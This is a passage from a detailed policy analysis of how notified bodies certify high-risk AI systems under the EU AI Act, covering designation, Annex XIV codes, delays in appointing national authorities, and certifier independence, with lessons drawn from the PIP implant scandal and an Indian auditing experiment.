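If a notified body refuses a certificate because the training data are unsuitable, it must explain what was wrong with them, and the developer must retrain the system before applying for a new assessment. For example, if the training images contained too few older women, adding a warning to the instructions would not be enough, and the developer would have to find better images and train the model again. For a large model, this could cost far more than the assessment itself, so developers have good reason to check their data early.

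A certificate is valid for the period it states, which can be up to four years for Annex III systems such as face recognition and up to five years for Annex I products. The notified body can extend it after a new assessment, each time by up to the same maximum.

If a notified body finds that a certified system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, whichever is proportionate. It can first give the developer a deadline to fix the problem, and the certificate stays in force if the developer meets it. The body must give reasons for its decision.

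Article 44 requires an appeal procedure against a notified body's decisions, including those on certificates it has issued, but does not specify who may appeal or who decides the appeal. A developer who was refused a certificate is the most obvious person to appeal, but it is uncertain whether a banned fan's lawyer or a civil rights group could challenge a certificate they consider too generous.

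### Software that changes after certification

A certificate covers the system that the assessors examined, but developers update software frequently. Retraining a model can change its behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. A new version of the stadium system might make fewer mistakes on average but more with teenagers. Without any reassessment, the certificate would soon describe a version that nobody used, but if every update required a new assessment, the developer might postpone improvements, including security fixes.

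Under Annex VII, the developer must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. It must also report any such change that it discovers later, for example if a supplier alters the licensed model without warning. The notified body then decides whether it can approve the change with a supplement to the certificate or whether the system needs a new assessment, as it does after a substantial modification.

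The Act also lets a developer plan changes in advance. The developer describes them in the technical documentation, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant, and the assessors examine this plan during the original assessment. The Act explicitly exempts planned changes from a new assessment only for systems that keep learning after sale, and this exemption also applies under internal control. But the general definition of a substantial modification also excludes foreseen changes, so a developer that retrains its software in-house can probably plan changes in the same way.

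A usable plan for the stadium might allow retraining every three months on new images from the same gates. The developer would release a new version only if it wrongly flagged no more than one visitor in 10,000 and missed no more than a stated share of banned fans, in every age group and for every skin colour. The assessors could check these limits and the tests behind them before the first sale. The plan would not cover replacing the model with a completely different one. It also would not cover adding a function that guessed visitors' moods, which would change the system's purpose.

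Assessors cannot check a plan that promises only "regular performance improvements". Under internal control, the developer would judge such a plan itself, but a notified body can reject it. The notified body still needs agreed measures of accuracy and bias to tell a good plan from a bad one, so the missing standards are a problem here too.

Developers must report changes that could affect compliance, but Annex VII does not specify whether this includes planned changes. The safest reading is that planned changes need no new assessment, but the developer should still tell the notified body about any that could affect compliance. If notified bodies interpret this differently from one another, some developers will need approval for updates that others can release immediately.

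A system can also get worse without any change to its software, for example if the stadium installs new cameras or its visitors change. The notified body must periodically audit the developer's quality management, which is its one regular opportunity to notice such a decline. It may enter the premises where the developer designs and tests its systems, and it may retest certified systems during an audit. Annex VII sets no interval for these audits and does not require new tests, so detecting a decline depends heavily on how often each notified body chooses to audit and how thoroughly it checks.

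### Which parts apply to regulated products

For products that follow their own law's procedure, such as the infusion pump with an AI safety component, the amended Article 43(3) applies only these points of Annex VII:

- point 3, on the assessment of the quality management system;
- points 4.3 to 4.5, on the technical documentation, access to data, further tests and access to the model;
- the fifth paragraph of point 4.6, on retraining a system with unsuitable data;
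- point 5, on audits and other checks of the quality management system.

The amendment added the two points on quality management, and the lawmakers described this addition as a technical correction. A manufacturer can build the AI Act's requirements into the quality management system it already has under the law covering its product. The Commission must also request standards that help manufacturers comply with both laws together.

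The list omits point 4.7, under which the notified body approves changes. If the pump's manufacturer wants to retrain the component that detects dangerous doses, it must first consult the rules on changes in medical device law. The rule on substantial modifications in Article 43(4) still applies to the pump.

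## How is a notified body appointed, and will there be enough?

A company that wants to certify AI systems must apply to a national authority and show that it is competent, and the Commission and the other member states can then object. By June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had appointed an authority to receive these applications. The rules for biometric systems start in December 2027 and those for products in August 2028, which leaves little time to appoint the assessors.

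### From application to designation

A testing company must apply to the notifying authority of the country where it is established. A company in Milan that wants to certify software that recognises emotions would therefore apply to the Agency for Digital Italy. Springflod's *Article 29 Application of a conformity assessment body for notification*, an online copy of the original provision, requires the company to describe the assessments it wants to carry out, the procedures it would follow and the types of AI systems it claims to be competent for. The company must also attach its accreditation certificate, if it has one.

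If a company has an accreditation certificate, the national accreditation body has already done much of the checking. Otherwise, the company must prove with other documents that it meets the requirements, and the notifying authority has to assess those documents. In Hungary, the accreditation authority is also the notifying authority.

If the Agency for Digital Italy is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states through NANDO, the Commission's database of notified bodies. They have two weeks to object if the company is accredited and two months if it is not, according to Bluenote Logic, which publishes a list of obligations under the Act. If the company is not accredited, the agency must also send the evidence of the company's competence and explain how it will monitor the company. The longer period makes sense because nobody outside Italy will have seen that evidence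 before.

If nobody objects, the company can start work. If somebody does, the Commission consults Italy and the company, then decides whether the designation is justified. The Commission gives each notified body an identification number and publishes a list showing what each one may assess. Designation in one member state is valid in all, so a Finnish developer could hire the company in Milan.

The notifying authority monitors the company afterwards. The company may subcontract tests only if the provider agrees and the subcontractor meets the same requirements, and the company remains fully responsible for the work. If the authority has sufficient reason to think the company no longer meets the requirements, it must investigate, and it can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. It then has three months to report on how this affects the certificates the company has issued, and it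 orders the company to suspend or withdraw any that it should not have issued.

Such a withdrawal can harm a provider even if its own system is sound. Under Article 36, the provider's certificate can stay valid for nine months, but only if a national authority confirms that the system poses no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for it. If only two or three bodies can assess emotion recognition, the provider may not find another with time to take on its system.

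Article 37 also requires the Commission to investigate, where necessary, when there are reasons to doubt a notified body's competence. If it finds that the body does not meet the requirements, it asks the member state to act, and if the state does nothing, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation. This guards against national authorities being too lenient with certifiers from their own country. However, the Commission does not routinely inspect notified bodies, so somebody has to notice a problem and report it.

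Certifiers outside the EU can act as notified bodies only if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet equivalent requirements. Otherwise, a British or American certifier needs a company in a member state.

### What a certifier must be able to do

*Article 31*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, lists the requirements for notified bodies. A notified body must be independent of the companies it assesses. It must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI systems, data and data computing, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It must also know enough to judge any work it outsources, and keep up with the relevant standards. It needs suitable cybersecurity, as well as suitable liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability.

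Article 31 sets no minimum number of staff and names no qualifications, so two notifying authorities could set quite different requirements. One might accept an experienced software auditor who has taken a course in machine learning, while another might insist on people who have trained face-recognition models and know how to fool them.

Accreditation should reduce such differences, but only if accreditors in different countries use the same standard for the same job, which they have not always done. European co-operation for Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, warns in *EA Accreditation for Notification (AfN) Project* (2026) that different choices of standard can make accreditations hard to compare. It therefore names one preferred standard for each assessment procedure. Its members have had to use these standards since April 2023, unless a notifying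 authority has published a different choice. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the preferences are expert opinion and do not legally bind the member states.

| Standard | Who it is for | What accreditation shows | Use under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | The certifier can examine a product and decide whether to certify it | Preferred for Annex VII and for most product procedures |
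| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | The certifier can audit how a company organises its work | Preferred for some products assessed through the manufacturer's quality system, with added requirements on product knowledge |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | The laboratory can carry out stated tests reliably | A certifier accredited under ISO/IEC 17065 must meet the relevant parts when it tests |
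| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | The certifier can audit a company against ISO/IEC 42001 | Not the preferred standard for Annex VII; mainly useful for voluntary certificates |

The accreditors chose ISO/IEC 17065 for the Annex VII procedure because the procedure includes both an audit of quality management and an examination of the technical documentation. A certifier accredited only under ISO/IEC 17021-1 would be qualified only for the audit. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements but also covers only auditors of management systems, who can check whether a company has a sensible procedure for testing its software but cannot necessarily tell whether the software works.

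Jacobs and colleagues consider the standards for certifiers well suited to the AI Act, even for products, because accreditors add requirements on product knowledge where ISO/IEC 17021-1 alone would be too narrow. But meeting these requirements doesn't prove AI expertise, since an auditor who understands a product such as radio equipment may still not know how a neural network fails.

Two other matters are unsettled. Some commenters on the accreditors' choices objected that ISO/IEC 17065 does not mention professional judgement, and the project team answered that the general requirement of competence covers it. That requirement is a weak basis for assessing AI, because assessors must decide what counts as appropriate accuracy while most of the standards are missing. The accreditors still need to agree which parts of ISO/IEC 17021-1 apply when a certifier accredited under ISO/IEC 17065 audits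 a quality management system, as Annex VII requires.

European co-operation for Accreditation notes that the medical device laws do not use accreditation to demonstrate a notified body's competence. Many medical device certifiers may therefore apply under the AI Act without an accreditation certificate, which means more work for the notifying authority and the longer period for objections.

### The codes in Annex XIV

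The 2026 amendment added Annex XIV, which lists the codes that define what each notified body may assess. Applicants and notifying authorities must use these codes.

| Group | Code | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Product (AIP) | 0102 to 0112 | One code for each of the 11 product laws in Section A of Annex I |
| Biometric (AIB) | 0201 | Remote biometric identification |
| | 0202 | Biometric categorisation |
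| | 0203 | Emotion recognition |
| Technology (AIH) | 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert systems, search and optimisation |
| | 0201 to 0205 | Machine learning on structured data, on signals and audio, on text, or on images and video; systems that learn from their environment |
| | 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models |
| | 0401 | Other emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI" |

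The product and biometric codes describe what a system is or does, and the technology codes describe how it works. A notifying authority can combine them. To certify the stadium's face-recognition system, a certifier would need AIB 0201 and, because the system processes images, AIH 0204. To certify an infusion pump that detects dangerous doses from sensor readings, a certifier would need AIP 0111, the code for medical devices, and probably AIH 0202, the code for signals.

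Expertise in both AI and the product matters because an organisation can have one without the other. A certifier may have examined infusion pumps for 20 years without testing a neural network, and a machine-learning laboratory may know nothing about how nurses use a pump.

The codes may let a certifier assess voice software without having shown that it can test audio. For example, if the helpline software that infers from callers' voices whether they are angry runs on a general-purpose model, a certifier needs AIB 0203 for emotion recognition and AIH 0301 for the technology. It does not seem to need AIH 0202, the code for audio, because that code belongs to a group that excludes generative AI and general-purpose systems. The certifier could have earned AIH 0301 by showing that it can test text-only chatbots. If the product also contains an ordinary machine-learning program that measures pitch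 and volume, the certifier would probably need the audio code as well.

To assess this software properly, the certifier would need people who know how weak the link between voice and emotion can be and can check whether the software mistakes a regional accent for anger. It would need others who can test a model whose answers change with small changes to its instructions. It would also need recordings of callers of different ages and languages, and a laboratory that meets the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17025. The codes specify which fields the certifier must cover, but the notifying authority decides how much knowledge is enough.

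### What can a code for emerging technologies attest?

Agentic AI systems plan and carry out tasks in several steps, often using other software. An agent in a hospital might read a patient's records, order a test and change the settings of a device. Checking single answers is not enough to test an agent, because a small early mistake can lead to a harmful action ten steps later, and the agent may take different steps each time.

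It is unclear which agents AIH 0401 covers. The code is for emerging technologies "not covered by other codes", but AIH 0301 already covers systems based on general-purpose models, and many agents run on those models. On a literal reading, such agents need only AIH 0301, and the words "including Agentic AI" apply mainly to agents built without general-purpose models. The lawmakers probably wanted certifiers of agents to show additional expertise. If so, it is safest for a notifying authority to require both codes.

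AIH 0401 also covers technologies that do not exist yet. An authority granting the code in 2027 can check whether the certifier has good researchers, follows new work and has a procedure for deciding when a system is beyond its abilities, but it has no way to test the certifier on something invented in 2029. The code can therefore be evidence that a certifier is able to learn, but it is weak evidence that the certifier can assess a particular new system.

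Article 31 partly makes up for this. It requires a notified body to always have staff who know the relevant type of system, so the body should refuse a system that nobody on its staff understands, whatever codes it holds. A notifying authority could make this easier to enforce by asking holders of AIH 0401 to report each new kind of technology before they accept it. The Commission can also add a separate code for agents without a new law, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. A separate code would help only if there were also agreed methods for testing agents.

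### Easier entry for product certifiers

Many certifiers already work under the laws on medical devices, lifts, toys and other products, and the 2026 amendment makes it easier for them to take on AI work. They can reuse documents from their existing designations. A certifier designated under several of these laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act, and the resulting designation covers all of them.

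A certifier that seeks designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and go through one combined assessment, but only if the product law provides for this procedure. The amendment does not add the procedure to the product laws.

Another provision may help countries that do not yet have an AI notifying authority. The authority that designates certifiers under a product law also handles the single application, unless the member state chooses a different authority for the AI Act. These countries could therefore still process applications from certifiers of medical devices, for example, if the single procedure is available. They could not use this route for a company that wants to assess only biometric systems.

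Product certifiers can also assess high-risk AI before they are designated under the Act, but only if the authority that designated them under product law has already assessed their independence and competence against four paragraphs of Article 31 (Article 43(3)). One of these, paragraph 11, requires staff with experience of the relevant types of AI systems. Few authorities would have had a reason to check for such experience when they designated a certifier of lifts or toys. If notifying authorities read the condition strictly, many certifiers will have to be designated under the Act first.

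How long the power lasts is also uncertain. Recital 18 of the amendment describes a power to assess AI systems for 18 months from 27 July 2026, until late January 2028. Article 43(3) sets no end date but requires the certifiers to apply for designation by 28 January 2028. The rules for products start on 2 August 2028, about six months later.

If the recital is right, the power ends before any manufacturer is obliged to have its AI assessed. It would be useful only to manufacturers that want an early assessment, and every certifier would need a full designation by August 2028. If the article's wording prevails, a certifier that applies on time can probably keep assessing products until the authority has ruled on its application. The second reading is more convincing, because recitals help to interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and an interim power that ends six months before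 assessment becomes mandatory would serve little purpose.

The article does not specify what happens to a certifier that misses the deadline, or to the certificates of one whose application later fails. This could leave manufacturers with certificates from such a certifier unsure whether they must have their products assessed again. The Commission could settle these points in guidance well before January 2028.

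None of this helps providers of biometric systems. The transitional power covers only products, although the biometric rules start eight months earlier.

### How many authorities and certifiers are there?

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities. A week before the deadline, 21 of them had not submitted a national law to implement the Act, and 13 had not announced which authorities they would choose, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study on ai-regulation.com. The study says the work was delayed in France because authorities reportedly disagreed about who should do what, in Luxembourg because parliament was still examining the bill, and in Germany because of early elections.

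The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, keeps a list of the national authorities. This was the position in its update of 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

| Position in June 2026 | Number | Member states |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying and market surveillance authorities appointed | 9 | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
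| Proposed or announced, or only one appointed | 12 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither appointed | 6 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Countries in the middle group had at most proposed a notifying authority. Some may have finished the process since then. Poland's lower house had adopted its law six days before the update, and Germany's government had approved a bill in February.

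Even the figure of nine may be too high. The list includes Denmark because of a law that took effect in August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper article, reported a year later that Denmark had not yet appointed its national supervisor. Both can be true if the 2025 law covers only some of the duties under the Act.

Countries may also appoint authorities that are unable to assess a certifier. Finland and Ireland have each named four notifying authorities and Slovenia five, while a Dutch bill proposes ten. Splitting the work by sector keeps it with people who know the products, but each authority then needs to have its own AI experts or borrow them.

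It is unclear whether any member state had designated a notified body under the AI Act by early December 2026, but some certifiers have accreditation. In March, the testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for all three kinds of biometric system, and said it was the first. Two weeks later, the British standards and certification company BSI (2026) announced a "temporary accreditation" from the same council, also for all three.

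Even an accredited certifier needs a notifying authority to designate it before it can carry out conformity assessments under the Act, although DEKRA described itself as authorised to do so. In June, the Netherlands had only a bill for its notifying authorities and could not yet appoint certifiers. The two companies' choice of accreditor suggests that they applied there. If so, they had passed the technical examination before the country could appoint them. Both accreditations are also older than Annex XIV. They match its three biometric codes, but neither announcement specifies which AI technologies the accreditation covers.

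A certifier must apply in the country where it is established, so it cannot apply elsewhere if that country has no authority. A large company can get around this by applying through a subsidiary in a country that has one, such as Italy or Ireland, but a small laboratory in Vienna has to wait until Austria has an authority.

### The certifiers' warning

Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, predicts "a failed implementation" of the Act for those devices. It complains that legislators left almost two years largely unused, and that delaying the product rules by one year does not make up for this. It expects designation procedures to start in early 2027 at best, which would leave less than two years to designate the notified bodies and then assess the devices. With the standards late as well, it expects bottlenecks near the deadline. An earlier article, Medtech Insight's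 *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*, reported that some member states were also late in appointing the authorities.

Team-NB's members would benefit from a quick, light designation process, because they earn money from assessments that they can sell only if they are designated. But they also know better than most how long designation takes.

Part of Team-NB's warning is too pessimistic. It wrote that designation could begin only after the EU and the member states had adopted further rules. But the list of codes it was waiting for has been in force since July 2026, and according to recital 18, certifiers can apply at any time. In a country such as Ireland, where the medicines regulator is one of the notifying authorities, nothing in the Act prevents a medical certifier from applying now. Certifiers in Austria or Belgium may have to wait until after early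 2027.

### Will the certifiers be ready?

Team-NB points to earlier experience with product laws but gives no figures for how long designations took or how many certificates came late. The timetable is tight even if designation takes a year, which is a moderate assumption. A certifier that applies in January 2027 would then be ready in January 2028, about a month after the biometric rules start and seven months before the product rules do. It would still have to carry out the assessments after that.

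The exemption for systems already on the market should reduce the number of assessments needed at first. If the standards are finished, biometric providers could do without a notified body.

Staffing may be the harder problem. Many product certifiers will have to compete with technology companies to hire AI experts while carrying on with their ordinary work.

Whether there will be enough notified bodies depends on which codes they hold as well as how many there are. Ten bodies that can assess images would be no use to the provider of the helpline software if none of them held the codes for emotion recognition and generative AI. The Commission could publish the number of applications and designations for each combination of codes, and the waiting times. Providers would then know by mid-2027 where the gaps were, in time for certifiers to hire people or for lawmakers to change the transitional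 rules.

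## Can a body paid by the company it certifies be independent?

The company that makes the stadium's face-recognition system chooses and pays its own notified body. If the assessors are strict, the company can take its next product, and later the renewal of its certificate, to another notified body. A notified body that refuses a certificate may keep the fee for that assessment, but it risks losing the later audits, supplements and renewals.

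The shortage of notified bodies will weaken this pressure at first, because a body with a waiting list can easily replace a client that leaves. But the shortage makes a lax body harder to punish, because its clients may not find another if it loses its designation.

### What the Act forbids

Articles 31 and 33 contain most of the Act's independence rules. They deal with ownership, advice and outsourcing more thoroughly than with money.

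| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system | A certifier with a stake in the result | The fee |
| No part in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI, and no consultancy that could compromise the certifier's judgement | Assessors who judge their own advice | Sister companies, which the rule does not mention, and the sale of other certificates to the same client |
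| Documented procedures to protect impartiality | Careless handling of conflicts of interest | The certifier writes the procedures itself |
| Confidentiality, except towards the notifying authority | Leaks of trade secrets | Outsiders cannot see how thorough an assessment was |
| Liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability | A certifier too poor to pay damages | Victims still need a right to claim |
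| Subcontractors must meet the same requirements, and the provider must agree to their use | Outsourcing to an unqualified or biased laboratory | The provider can reject a strict laboratory |

The Act sets no fee scale and does not limit how much of its income a notified body may earn from one client. It also has no explicit rule on staff pay. The New Legislative Framework, which the Act otherwise follows closely, has a model provision that the pay of a certifier's managers and assessors may not depend on how many assessments they do or on the results, but Articles 31 and 33 of the Act omit it. A notifying authority could still object to a bonus for every certificate issued, but it would have to argue that the bonus breaches the notified body's general duty to organise itself so as to stay impartial.

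Another gap is that developers can withdraw an application before it is refused. Notified bodies tell one another about refusals, but if the assessors warn the stadium system's developer that its training data will not pass, and the developer withdraws before they decide, there is no refusal to report. The developer must declare that it has not made the same application elsewhere, but it can argue that a slightly revised application is a new one. Medical device law closes this gap by requiring certifiers to tell one another about withdrawn applications.

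### How a certifier missed the PIP fraud

The Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) scandal shows how much a certifier can miss while following its usual procedures. PIP, a French manufacturer, sold almost a million breast implants filled with defective gel between 2001 and 2010, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. About 30,000 women in France were affected, and more than 18,000 of them had the implants removed.

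PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. It approved PIP's quality management system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the design file and certified the design in March 2004. The file named a silicone gel from the supplier NuSil, but by then PIP had been using a different, unapproved gel for about 17 months, according to France's highest civil court (Cour de cassation, *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*, 2023).

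PIP removed its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records, and its employees hid the gel when they learned that an audit was coming. TÜV announced all eight of its visits between 1998 and 2008, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), so the employees always had time to hide it. The newspaper counts 13 checks between October 1997 and January 2010, none of which uncovered a breach.

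However, PIP had not falsified its records of the approved gel. They showed that it bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. Anyone who compared the two figures would have seen that the implants must contain something else. A phone call to NuSil would also have revealed the substitution. The French health products agency discovered it during an inspection in March 2010.

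It is unclear whether TÜV's auditors saw PIP's purchase records. The German courts worked on the basis that TÜV had never consulted PIP's business documents. The French judges found that TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department at audits from November 2004 onwards, and that auditors had said checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of such an audit. On the French account, TÜV had access to the relevant records but missed what they showed.

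TÜV argued in court that the comparison was much harder than it sounds. PIP bought many materials for many products, so an auditor would have had to separate out one gel, allow for old stock and cancelled orders, and calculate how much each implant needed. TÜV saw no reason to do this without a sign that something was wrong, and it argued that PIP's implants had not ruptured unusually often between 2002 and 2007. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), a statement issued after the judgment, adds that the company's role was to verify procedures, not to test finished products. It also points out that the criminal courts treated the company as a victim of the fraud.

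The courts blamed TÜV for a lack of vigilance, and their judgments do not show that it ignored the gel to keep a client. A certifier paid by the state could have been lax too. The fee may still have played a part, because surprise visits and detailed checks of purchases cost money and annoy clients. A certifier has a commercial reason to skip them if its competitors do.

An AI developer could commit the same fraud more easily. It could get certification for a carefully trained face-recognition model, then install a cheaper one at a stadium. Assessors who read the documents and visited by appointment would see only the certified model. To catch the developer, they could visit the stadium unannounced and compare the installed file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, with the certified model's. They could also check whether the developer's computing bills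 and data licences match the training it described.

### What must a notified body look for?

Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient in Germany, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that TÜV's contract was with PIP alone, that certification was not meant to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough unless someone suspected a problem. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what the medical devices directive required.

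The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, the body must take all steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The judges reasoned that the body's duty to withdraw unjustified certificates would be meaningless if it could ignore such evidence. They also held, contrary to the German appeal court, that notified bodies exist to protect the product's end users.

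This ruling gives certifiers an incentive to check less. The evidence against PIP was in its purchase records, which a notified body has no general duty to read. A body that reads less finds fewer warning signs, and so has less duty to investigate. The French courts avoided this problem in PIP's case because TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department. The missing gel therefore counted as a warning sign, whereas auditors who had skipped that check might have had a better defence.

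The ruling interprets the old medical devices directive, but a court would probably read the AI Act similarly. Like the directive, the Act aims to protect health and safety, and it also aims to protect fundamental rights. It gives notified bodies a similar duty to act when a certified system no longer complies. If a customer complained that the stadium system had started mistaking one teenager for another, the notified body could not easily justify waiting until its next scheduled audit.

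### Who compensates the victims?

The EU court left liability to national law and added that a duty to take out insurance does not by itself give victims a right to compensation from the certifier. The AI Act also requires insurance without creating such a right, so a person harmed by a badly certified system may have a claim against the certifier in one member state but not in another.

French courts took ten years to settle whether TÜV was at fault. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence disagreed in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. On retrial, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) found TÜV and its French sister company liable, though only for a limited period, and awarded the women provisional payments of €3,000 or €6,000.

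By then, the Aix court had also found against TÜV in a separate case. It admitted the claims of 13,456 women and confirmed a provisional payment of €3,000 each, about €40 million in total. It rejected the claims of another 6,205 because their documents did not prove they had the certified model, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). In a later case, the same court ordered TÜV to pay 13 victims an average of €16,555, according to a statement by their lawyers reported in Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

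In May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duties, but overturned most of the rest of the 2021 Aix judgment and sent the case to the appeal court in Lyon. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants certified from April 2001, although PIP's fraud began in late 2002 and the Aix court itself found that TÜV should have noticed it in November 2004. The Cour de cassation partly overturned the Paris ruling on the same day (Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° Z 22-11.541* (2023)). Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two 2024 rulings by the same court on the PIP implants, under which a certifier can be liable if it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect.

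The French sister company had carried out audits as TÜV's subcontractor, and the court upheld its liability too. A laboratory that tests a voice system for a notified body may therefore face claims itself, at least in France, even though the notified body answers for its subcontractors under the AI Act.

Claims over AI would often be harder to prove. A PIP implant is a physical object that an expert can examine, yet thousands of women could not show which model they had. A visitor wrongly turned away from the stadium would need to prove which version of the software raised the alarm, that the notified body should have noticed the fault, and that the mistake caused a loss that a court will compensate. The system's logs could help identify the version, but the other two points would be expensive to argue in a case about a missed football match. Liability may deter certifiers from negligence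 that injures patients, but it will do less to prevent small, unfair errors spread over many people.

### The reforms after PIP

The EU tightened the supervision of medical device certifiers in 2013. The Commission recommended unannounced audits and introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states examine a certifier together with its national authority. This meant a certifier could no longer rely on a friendly authority at home. The law firm CMS's commentary, *French PIP/TÜV decision*, said that these changes and the French liability ruling together could have far-reaching implications for certifiers.

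The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 gave these reforms a stronger legal basis. It required an unannounced audit of each manufacturer at least once every five years, with tests on a sample of devices. For the highest risk class, certifiers also had to check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials bought matched the number of finished devices, a comparison that would have exposed PIP. As a general rule, a lead auditor could not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

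The AI Act adopts little of this for the systems in Annex III. Other countries can object to a certifier's designation, but they rely on documents and do not visit it. Annex VII does not mention unannounced visits, which even the directive that applied to PIP expressly allowed. A notified body could write them into its contract with the developer, but this would put off some clients if its competitors did not do the same. The infusion pump with an AI safety component is better covered because its certifier must also follow medical device law.

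### The Gujarat trial

PIP is a single case, so it cannot show how often client-paid certifiers get things wrong. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) gives better evidence, from an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat required industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to choose and pay an auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Working with the regulator, four economists randomly moved 233 of 473 plants to a new system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technical staff then repeated a random sample of the measurements to check them. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate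 they had been.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which would be unlikely if the auditors were reporting honestly. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

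Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. They were responding to different incentives, so it is unlikely that the old system had simply attracted dishonest people.

The plants received all the changes together, so the trial can't show which had the largest effect. Random assignment might achieve little without back-checks, or back-checks alone might have been enough. This matters for the EU because back-checks would be much easier to introduce there than a new way of choosing and paying certifiers.

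European AI certifiers also differ from the Gujarat auditors in ways that should make outright lying rarer. They need a designation they can lose, many will have accreditation, and most sell other services under the same name. I would not expect anything like the gap between 7% and 59%.

The larger difference is that auditors check a chimney's emissions against a numerical limit, so a second measurement can expose a false report. The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, which leaves room for judgement. A certifier that wants to please a client can choose the more convenient of two defensible interpretations, and a back-check could not prove that it did anything wrong. Precise standards would therefore help independence as well as consistency.

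An AI system is easier to re-test than a chimney in one respect, because a chimney's emissions change from hour to hour, while a laboratory can run a stored copy of the certified software on the same test images again. If the developer reported one false alarm per 1,000 visitors and a second laboratory finds five using the same images and settings, someone has to explain the difference.

### What certifiers can say in reply

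Certifiers are supervised even though their clients pay them. An accreditation body examines their procedures, watches their assessors at work and returns regularly. It also receives fees from the certifiers it checks, but each country has only one such body, so a certifier cannot easily switch to a more lenient one. This supervision is limited, however, because accreditation bodies mostly check whether a certifier works competently and follows its procedures, and do not normally re-test the products it has certified.

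Reputation is a stronger argument, because a certifier that loses its designation loses far more than one client. Suppose, with invented figures, that a notified body's AI business is worth €5 million and a lenient decision would preserve €80,000 in future fees from one developer. If exposure would destroy the business, leniency is profitable only when the chance of exposure is below 1.6%. If the developer instead accounts for €1.25 million of the business's value, leniency is profitable at any chance below 25%. A notified body that depends on a few large clients therefore needs closer supervision than one with many small ones.

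Reputation also keeps a notified body careful only if somebody notices its mistakes. A stadium operator needs a system with a valid certificate and has little reason to care which notified body issued it. TÜV's reputation did not stop the PIP breast implant fraud from lasting more than seven years, even though the implants were inside patients' bodies. The people harmed by a biased face-recognition system may never learn that it makes more mistakes with them than with others.

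Certifiers can also argue that competition for clients sustains their skills. A body that builds a good voice laboratory can win customers who want a quick and competent assessment, then use the income to buy better equipment. If an authority assigned work at random, the body with the best laboratory would get no more than one with the bare minimum of equipment. This objection to purely random assignment is reasonable, but an authority could meet it by giving more work to the bodies whose results are most often confirmed when someone else repeats their tests.

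### Which remedies would work for AI?

Having an authority assign the notified body would address the problem most directly, since a body does not need to please a developer who cannot choose it. This would require changing Article 43, and the authority would need enough bodies with the right codes to choose from. If only two bodies can assess the helpline software, the developer has a 50% chance of getting the one it prefers, even if the authority selects at random.

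The special procedure in Article 75(1e) for systems under the AI Office partly tests this idea, because it appears to take away the provider's choice of assessor without changing who pays. If these assessments turn out stricter than others, who chooses the assessor probably matters more than who pays.

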